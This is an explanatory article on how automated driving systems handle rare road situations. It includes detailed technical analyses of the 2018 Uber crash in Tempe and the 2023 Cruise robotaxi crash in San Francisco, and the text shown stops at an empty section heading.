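# Rare road situations and commonsense in automated driving

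## How does a driverless car decide what to do, and what is the long tail?

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) of hardware and software does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human at the wheel. Its most visible use is the robotaxi, a ride-hailing car that usually has nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, with about 4,000 cars in October 2026 according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Hubbard (2026) used state regulator data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's American rivals are Motional, Tesla and Zoox, and Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide run robotaxis in China.

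Driverless cars cope well with ordinary traffic. Their notable failures come in scenes that a person would understand at once, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, a pedestrian trapped under the car, a flooded street, or a fire crew at work. The long tail is engineers' term for the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common, and they call one such situation an edge case. Following one ordinary event through the software helps show why a car can manage thousands of junctions and then drive into a flood.

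### From the kerb to the brake

Suppose a woman steps off a kerb 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. The car will reach her in about 3.6 seconds. In that time the ADS has to find her and label her correctly (perception), forecast how she will move (prediction) and choose the car's path and speed (planning).

A driverless car senses the road mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and detail, so the car can tell a red light from a green one or read a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance and shape of objects, by day or night. Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also measures speed and keeps working in rain and fog that would obscure a camera's view. Waymo's sixth-generation design has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500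 metres (Waymo, 2024). According to Waymo (2026), its cars also carry microphones that can often pick up a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

The software also has a detailed map, which the company made before the car carried passengers on that street. Usually, a person drives a sensor-equipped car along each route to record the lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs, slopes and buildings. The software works out exactly where the car is by matching what the sensors detect against this record. Because the computer doesn't have to work out the permanent layout afresh, it has more capacity for whatever is new or moving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", a term from statistics for a starting estimate that new evidence can revise. In the case of the woman on the kerb, the map shows where the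 kerb and any crosswalk are, but it has no information about her.

An accident inquiry gives an unusually full public account of what happens next. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the workings of a test car that Uber was running in 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras and classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything it could not identify. The software also kept a record of where each object had been, called its tracking history, and used it to work out the object's speed and heading. A single snapshot might show only a person at the edge of the road, but several in a row can show that the person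 is walking towards the car's lane.

The software's predictions depended heavily on how it labelled each object. It generated several possible paths for each object from the object's tracking history and the typical goal of its class. If it labelled something in a traffic lane a "vehicle", it assigned the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" and treated it as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could use her measured speed to predict that she would cross, as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian. This condition was not met in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

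The planner uses the forecast to choose the car's motion, and an early forecast lets it brake more gently. Suppose the woman walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the strip of road in the car's path begins 3 metres from the kerb and is 2 metres wide. She will enter the strip after about 2.1 seconds and leave it after about 3.6, just as the car arrives. A planner that has this forecast as she leaves the kerb can stop the car gently, because at a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared the car needs only about 21 of its 40 metres. A planner that reacts only once she is in the strip has about 16 metres left and must brake at roughly 4 metres per second squared, even if the brakes respond instantly. At a high enough speed, or if the car detects her late enough, even full braking cannot stop it in time.

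Uber's system was a prototype, and designs have since changed. Waymo describes its current cars as working in the same order, including forecasting many possible paths for every road user, but perception, prediction and planning need not be separate programs. Waymo has replaced many of its specialised modules with fewer, larger neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast component combines the sensor data and identifies objects, while a slower one handles scenes that need interpretation. The slower component is a vision-language model (VLM), a large AI model trained on images and text that can describe a scene and reason about it in words.

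Tesla went further and replaced its older code with an "end-to-end" design, in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies, and points to a Waymo research model that also maps camera data directly to a planned path. Waymo objects to a pure end-to-end system because engineers cannot easily find out why it made a mistake, so it runs separate software that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In any architecture, a wrong label, a wrong forecast and a bad choice of path are different faults that need different fixes.

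### The edges of the design

No company claims that its ADS can drive anywhere. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a company designs its ADS to operate. Uber's cars in Tempe were limited to premapped routes and a top speed of 45 mph, with no highways and no heavy rain or snow. The domain can shrink as well as grow. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reported in November that Waymo had suspended freeway rides in every market after California barred its driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones.

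When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out that, despite the name, this stopped state need not be the one with the least risk. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives the example of an ADS that loses its sensors when the car hits a deer and can only stop in a live traffic lane, although the car itself could still have reached the shoulder.

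In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer the car's questions or suggest a path, but do not normally steer it. California's rules distinguish this from remote driving, in which a person brakes, steers and accelerates the car in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, so staff could not give every car continuous attention.

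### Three meanings of "rare"

Road situations can be rare individually but common in total. If there were 1,000 kinds of strange situation, each occurring once in a million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would expect to meet any particular kind once a century, but would meet a strange situation of some kind about ten times a year. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would meet about 4,000 strange situations a week, including about four of each kind.

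The proportion of strange situations in real driving depends on what one counts as strange. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of difficult scenes from Waymo's driving, began with an automated search that kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the material. People then reviewed the results and threw out about 70% of them, leaving 0.03%, which implies roughly 2,000 miles out of nearly seven million. The same share of four million miles a week would be about 1,200 miles. That figure reflects one team's criteria and the places where the cars already drove, and a flooded city or an unfamiliar country might yield far more.

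"Rare" can also mean three things. A situation may be rare on the road, meaning that hardly any driver encounters it. For example, few people have stopped their car with a pedestrian underneath.

A situation may instead be common in the world but rare in the training data, the recorded examples from which the software learned. Snow is routine in Minneapolis but nearly absent from the recordings of a fleet that has driven only in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

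Designers may also never have considered a situation, so that no object class, rule or test covers it, however often it happens. Uber's treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks comes close to this, since people cross streets there every day. Under the California regulator's rules, the contents of a safety case, a company's structured argument for safety, include an account of how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". A company cannot list its unknown scenarios, so it can only show how it searches for them.

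More driving will fill a gap in the training data if the situation is common where the new miles are driven. More driving alone helps less with a situation that nobody considered, because a person or program must first find it in the recordings and then give the software a way to represent it. Waymo has automated part of this search with a model called the Critic, which reviews road and simulated driving and flags undesirable behaviour. The Critic can flag only the kinds of trouble that its makers or its training have equipped it to detect.

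### What commonsense means on a road

Human drivers also meet unfamiliar situations, but they can use commonsense to interpret them. Commonsense here means everyday knowledge of how objects, materials and people behave, and little of it comes from driving. Four kinds of commonsense come up repeatedly in the failures of driverless cars.

**Things persist when unseen.** A child who walks behind a parked van is still there. Tracking software must be designed to represent this or learn it, because the simplest thing for it to do when the sensors lose someone is to drop the record. Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 that behaved as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian whom another car had struck a few feet away.

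**Materials behave in known ways.** Deep water is the most important example here. Its flat surface may look like wet asphalt, but the water can stall or float a car, and it hides whatever lies beneath. People judge the depth from indirect signs, such as a kerb that disappears or a parked car with its wheels half under water.

**People have aims, and they break rules.** They cross against the light when they are late, and they step into traffic to save a dog. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of a ball that rolls into the street. A driver slows down because a child may come after it. The driver has to consider both a child who is out of sight and the child's wish to get the ball back, so the inference also draws on persistence.

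**Some scenes mean "keep out" without a sign.** Most drivers would stop if they saw a hose across the road, smoke and people in helmets running towards a house, even if the lane was otherwise clear. A planner that checks only for obstacles and traffic signs would have nothing to make it stop there.

Yu and colleagues believe that the main bottleneck has moved from perception to this kind of reasoning. They base much of their case on earlier surveys, the stated motives of people who build new methods, and reports from Waymo and Cruise. Crash records are a better test of the claim. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that perception is not solved and that poor reasoning can make perception errors worse.

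Developers propose two remedies. The first is more driving data: a company records its fleet's miles, picks out the difficult moments, retrains the software on them, and simulates rare events. The second is general world knowledge: a large AI model trained on text and images from well beyond driving interprets scenes that are missing from the driving data. Waymo uses both. Its VLM gives "hints" about things like a police officer's hand signals, while faster software controls the car, because the company finds VLMs too slow for real-time driving and weak at judging space. Yu and colleagues would make the reasoning model the core that coordinates the whole system, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet reconciled its slow deliberation with control decisions that must be made within milliseconds.

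## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a woman pushing a bicycle?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed self-driving cars, and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car was travelling at about the 45 mph limit. At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was walking across the northbound lanes from the central median, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres further north. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

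The car's radar detected the woman in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 107 metres away. According to the NTSB, the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem was in the steps between detecting an object and braking for it.

### Five seconds of changing labels

Investigators rebuilt the sequence from the data that the ADS had recorded, in which "other" means an unidentified object.

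| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane | None |
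| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Emergency; no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Alarm and gradual slowdown |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, its predictions alternated between a stationary object in the next lane and one moving along that lane in the same direction as the car. Under either prediction, the Volvo could drive past without slowing. It slowed by about 1 mph between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

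1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled her "other" and treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car into the space she was about to enter. Three-tenths of a second later, the car could no longer steer round her.

### The rules behind the forecasts

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software forecast an object's path from its label and tracking history. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. With only one position and no speed to work from, it usually forecast that the object would stay where it was. The software changed the woman's label at least seven times in four and a half seconds.

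When the software kept the same label for her a little longer, it had enough positions to forecast her movement. But it combined them with the goal for that class of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. So at 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

The software assumed that any object it classified as "other" was standing still, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

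The software also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it never labelled her a pedestrian, so it is unclear how much this rule mattered. The NTSB attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk in its account of the log, and says that the design did not consider jaywalkers, but in its analysis it lists the failure to classify her and the lack of a crossing goal as separate faults. If the software had labelled her correctly and kept the label, it might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, even without a crossing goal.

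The last rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (the rate of build-up is called jerk). On detecting an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, although no alarm prompted her to. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to the limits. If such braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber designed the car not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

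Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for no reason. The worry is understandable. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Investigators did not say how many of those collisions, if any, followed needless braking.

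### How late was too late?

The braking limits determine when the car had to start braking to stop in time. A speed of 44 mph is 19.7 metres per second. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². In that time the car loses 4.9 metres per second (½ × 5 × 1.4²) and travels about 25 metres. Stopping from the remaining 14.8 metres per second at a steady 7 m/s² takes another 16 metres (14.8² ÷ 14). The full stop takes about 41 metres, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds at 44 mph, so the software had to begin braking at least 2.1 seconds before the point of impact.

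At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had just relabelled her a bicycle and predicted that it would stand still in the next lane. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along that lane. The software therefore had no reason to brake when the car passed the last point at which it could have come to a full stop. The delay for emergencies began only at 1.2 seconds, when the car could no longer stop within its limits.

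The car did not need to stop completely, because arriving a little later would have given her time to walk clear. But the rules also prevented almost all late braking. The software defined an emergency as a collision that braking within the limits could not prevent. Waiting a second without slowing would then make the collision even harder to prevent, unless the hazard had eased in the meantime. If a person stayed in the car's path, the software would either brake before the 2.1-second mark or never brake hard.

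The car was travelling at 43 mph 1.2 seconds before the crash, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had begun braking at once, within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The difference is small because the car's braking could only build up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ on build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough figures assume brakes that respond instantly, but they suggest that the limit on build-up mattered more than the one-second delay in those last moments, and that the forecasts mattered more than either.

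The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system, City Safety, that could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake for them, but Uber had switched it off. Uber and Volvo regarded it as incompatible with Uber's automated driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety working, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to move out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

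Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. The system's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when braking would have begun. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, supports the result. At the crash speed, a standard 2017 XC90 either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

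### The operator and the company

The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the software, but mainly to the operator. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole drive. The inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

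Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. In the car's video, she seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the video. In a police test with the same car and similar lighting, an officer could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test doesn't establish when a typical driver would have noticed the woman.

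The agency named Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. It listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. On an earlier lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

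Uber had good reason to expect operators to break its phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it checked some of the camera footage and found 18 who had. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Supervisors still rarely reviewed footage unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* states that Uber's self-driving unit had no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, although it did have a technical team for system safety.

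Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then moved the note-taking to a tablet and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. In an emergency, the software relied on the operator to do any braking it would not do itself. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own automatic braking system, and it rarely checked whether the operator was watching the road.

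The agency said the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk was also a factor, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly suggested she was impaired. Another factor was Arizona's weak oversight, since the state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing even away from a crosswalk. It no longer held back braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency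 braking could stay on.

Each car again carried two people. A new camera system monitored whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road, sounded a chime after several seconds of inattention and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a separate safety department and brought in managers with aviation safety experience.

At investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. From that distance the car could have stopped at about 2.5 m/s², which is much gentler than emergency braking.

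The result is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the new software would handle other scenes. Uber ran the test itself, on a scene that its engineers had studied for months. The September version also included other changes, such as better detection of pedestrians and cyclists, so the test cannot show which change produced the result. Uber also reported that removing the delay had caused no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a single mile of road. Needless hard braking would be more dangerous at the speeds of up to 45 mph that they had driven in Tempe.

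### Was commonsense missing?

Anyone who saw the woman would have understood that she was crossing the road and would probably carry on, regardless of the signs. On this reading, the car lacked the everyday knowledge that people cross where they are not supposed to, and that an object is still the same object after an observer changes their mind about what it is. A similar loss of continuity occurred in the 2023 Cruise crash, when the car lost track of a pedestrian it had hit.

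Jaywalking was not rare on the roads where Uber tested. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, although the agency's analysis says "occasionally". The median at the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath, next to signs that forbade crossing. That June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day along about 500 feet of the road, though a musical event nearby probably inflated the numbers. There had been no pedestrian injuries there in ten years. In a statement attached to the report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and pointed out that over 70% of pedestrian deaths across the country happen between intersections.

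A woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night is less common than a person crossing on foot, and she may have been hard to classify because she had features of both a pedestrian and a bicyclist. But the software did not need the right label to forecast her movement. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her from the turn lanes into the left through lane. If the software had kept those positions and assumed that she would keep the same speed and direction, it should have placed her in the car's path with more than a second and a half left to start braking for a full stop. This straight-line projection is one of the oldest tracking methods, and it would have worked equally well for a shopping trolley or a loose horse.

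Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times and, if the operators were right, had repeatedly met people crossing between junctions. The software still could not assign such people the goal of crossing the road, and more driving would not have changed that.

A stronger argument for general knowledge is that engineers must think of each omission before they can repair it. The new crossing goal covers only pedestrians away from crosswalks. A model with broad knowledge of how people behave might have allowed for a crossing without a specific rule, and it might have recognised a person with a bicycle as a person. Experiments would be needed to test whether such a model could do this reliably and in time, since the Tempe record provides no evidence on this. Keeping the tracking history is a broader repair than the crossing goal because it helps with any object that the software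 mislabels.

Ordinary engineering was enough to solve this problem. Uber's staff already knew that people sometimes cross between junctions, since the company's training programme covered jaywalkers and had trainees practise on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. But before the crash, Uber had not built that expectation into its software.

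## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drive on with a pedestrian underneath it?

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, two cars were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco, facing south across Market Street. A person was driving the Nissan Sentra in the left lane. The other car was an empty robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. A moment later, the robotaxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

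Uber's software never labelled the woman in Tempe a pedestrian, but Cruise's software correctly labelled the woman in the Cruise crash 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and tracked her consistently until the Nissan struck her. Most of the failures were in the conclusions the software drew from things it had already detected.

The evidence comes largely from the company. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and, as an appendix, an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent worked from Cruise's data and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise blacked out large parts of the analysis before releasing it. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise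 concealed even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman, who merged the timelines of the two reports, advises readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light. Exponent's findings against Cruise therefore deserve more trust than its defences of the car.

### Seventeen seconds

The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | On the road | In the robotaxi's software |
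|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane; car speeds up from about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Car still accelerating, at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane, about to stop | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its lane; car at 17.6 mph |
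| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her along | Tracking becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | No braking; car at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | She is lying face down | First commands to brake and steer; car at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Diagnoses a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 | It moves off and drags her at up to 7.7 mph | Looks for a place to stop |
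| 5.8 | The drag continues | Detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | |

### What the software did not infer before the impact

Cruise's prediction software forecast a path for each road user, and the planner checked those paths against the robotaxi's own. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the paths forecast for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, the planner considered whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they might hit each other. A driver who saw a person standing in front of a moving car would expect a crash. The robotaxi had the information to expect one almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. Its only response was to shift slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of her, while it kept accelerating.

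Koopman thinks the car should have been going more slowly. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds the woman was in its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He suggests this may have broken California's crosswalk law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the person safe. The wording leaves some room for argument. His practical argument, that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's lane, is stronger.

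When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software still predicted that both would stay out of its lane. It did not allow for a struck person landing in the next lane. Nobody could have forecast exactly where she would land, since the Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds while it swerved left over the centre line and then back to the right. Koopman argues that this unpredictability is the reason not to ignore a crash in the adjacent lane. Exponent's speeds imply that the robotaxi was at this point about 23 metres from where it later hit her, so gentle, steady braking at about 1.3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. That is about half the deceleration the car would have needed in Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash.

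About a second after the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. It recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and otherwise registered an unknown object that it could not track accurately. Uber's software had discarded usable tracking history whenever it changed an object's label, whereas Cruise's struggled to follow a tumbling body. A person who disappears from tracking beside the car is probably still nearby, but the software did not keep assuming that she was there.

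A cruder check, which detected that something was occupying the road ahead, finally made the robotaxi brake. This check did not need to classify the object, and Uber's software had nothing as useful for an object it could not identify. But according to Koopman's timeline, the robotaxi's software predicted an imminent collision only 0.41 seconds before impact and sent its first commands 0.16 seconds after that. Braking had slowed the car by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

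### Could it have stopped?

The woman landed 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead of a car travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second). To stop in a distance d from a speed v, a car must decelerate at v² ÷ 2d. Here that is about 5.2 m/s², or just over 0.5 g, if the brakes respond instantly. If they took a fifth of a second to respond, the car would travel 1.6 metres before braking and would then need to decelerate at about 0.7 g.

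The brakes could probably have done that. Exponent estimated a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds from about this speed, which also works out at roughly 0.7 g. Allowing for the delay in the brakes, Exponent calculated that the system could have avoided contact completely by requesting braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed at that moment, so the software would have had no time to detect her, which took it about half a second.

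Koopman concludes that stopping in time was physically possible. He is right, but only for a car that responds instantly or starts to respond before the woman lands. Exponent, by contrast, concludes in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which puts the last moment to brake in time 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent accepts that braking a little earlier might have made the impact less severe, but it did not estimate by how much.

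Exponent also compared the car with a human driver. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so Exponent judged that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. If the last moment for braking was the same for a person, a driver would have had to brake within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact to stop in time, and only the quickest would have managed it. Some drivers would not have seen the first collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen, while others would have braked or swerved as soon as they saw it.

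Cruise has a reasonable defence for the first impact if the standard is an ordinary driver. Koopman objects to that standard. Companies promote driverless cars for their all-round sensors and fast reactions, and this one had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan when they collided. He accuses Exponent of changing its standard from a superhuman machine that can safely accelerate towards a pedestrian to an ordinary person who could not have reacted in time.

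### Why it set off again

After the robotaxi hit something, its collision detection system, a separate part of the software, estimated how serious the impact was and chose what the car should do. The location of the impact affected that choice, but the lost pedestrian label did not, because the system treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similar large object as a person.

To work out which side of the car had made contact, the system used tracking data from the last moments before impact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. So the system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

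That error changed the response. The robotaxi classed the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. This called for an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get the car to the edge of the road and out of traffic. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

A mapping error also contributed. The robotaxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, next to a cycle lane, which was an acceptable place for this kind of stop. But Cruise's map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software decided that the car still had to move. According to Exponent, a correct map would have removed that reason for moving, even though the software had misunderstood the collision. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that a car's behaviour after a crash must not depend on an error-free map.

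The robotaxi was stationary for about 0.05 seconds. During and after the collision, there were several signs that a person was underneath it. It had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then hit something in front of it. One of its front wheels had run over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The system was not designed to combine these signs and keep the car stopped while it determined what the car had hit.

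Exponent's harshest criticism of the car is that an alert and attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Feeling the bump would be enough for a driver to know to stop and check, without any special knowledge of lidar or crash dynamics.

The drag ended because the woman's body resisted the car's motion. This triggered the traction control 3.8 seconds after the impact, and the left rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The software, which had still not recognised that the car was dragging a person, wrongly attributed the mismatch to a vehicle malfunction and ordered a stop two seconds later. Exponent calls the stop immediate, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman thinks this fits a different category in Cruise's own scheme, in which the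 car slows gradually. Without the mismatch, the robotaxi could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or one full block, as Quinn Emanuel reports from a meeting of senior managers the next day.

Cruise's engineers designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The car had arguably reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped, 1.78 seconds after the impact, but it then drove on to reach a better one. A car can be stable and stopped with someone trapped beneath it, so Koopman would also require it to locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be under it, before it moves at all.

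### An "insane hypothetical"?

Cruise maintained that it could not reasonably have expected this sequence of events. When it released the findings, it said its car had "unavoidably struck" the woman. In notes for a meeting with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, staff had prepared the answer that nobody would expect the Nissan to speed up, hit a pedestrian and send her over its roof into the robotaxi's lane. According to Koopman, staff also called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to demand that the car should have handled such a sequence. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet while engineers worked on a fix.

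The company had some grounds for this. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault, though they cited the woman too. Smith warns that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become an incomplete summary of a crash that began when a human driver hit someone and fled.

Whether the event was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. A woman may never again be carried on one car's roof and dropped in front of another. But pedestrians often get stuck between lanes of traffic, cars sometimes hit them, and every driver who feels a bump has to decide whether to go on. A car that slows whenever someone is struck nearby does not need to predict where that person will land. Koopman makes a related argument that, within companies, developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable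 should not override methodical safety engineering.

Rarity is an even weaker explanation for the dragging than for the collision. Cruise had written a procedure for the robotaxi to follow after it hit a person, so its engineers had clearly foreseen that it might hit one. The procedure varied the response with where on the car the impact occurred. But the design had no safe response for when the software got that location wrong, even though the lidars see least close to the bumper, where a person who has just been hit may be. An engineer could have found that weakness by asking what the sensors could detect at the moment of impact, without imagining the Nissan's part in the crash.

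### The cost of staying put

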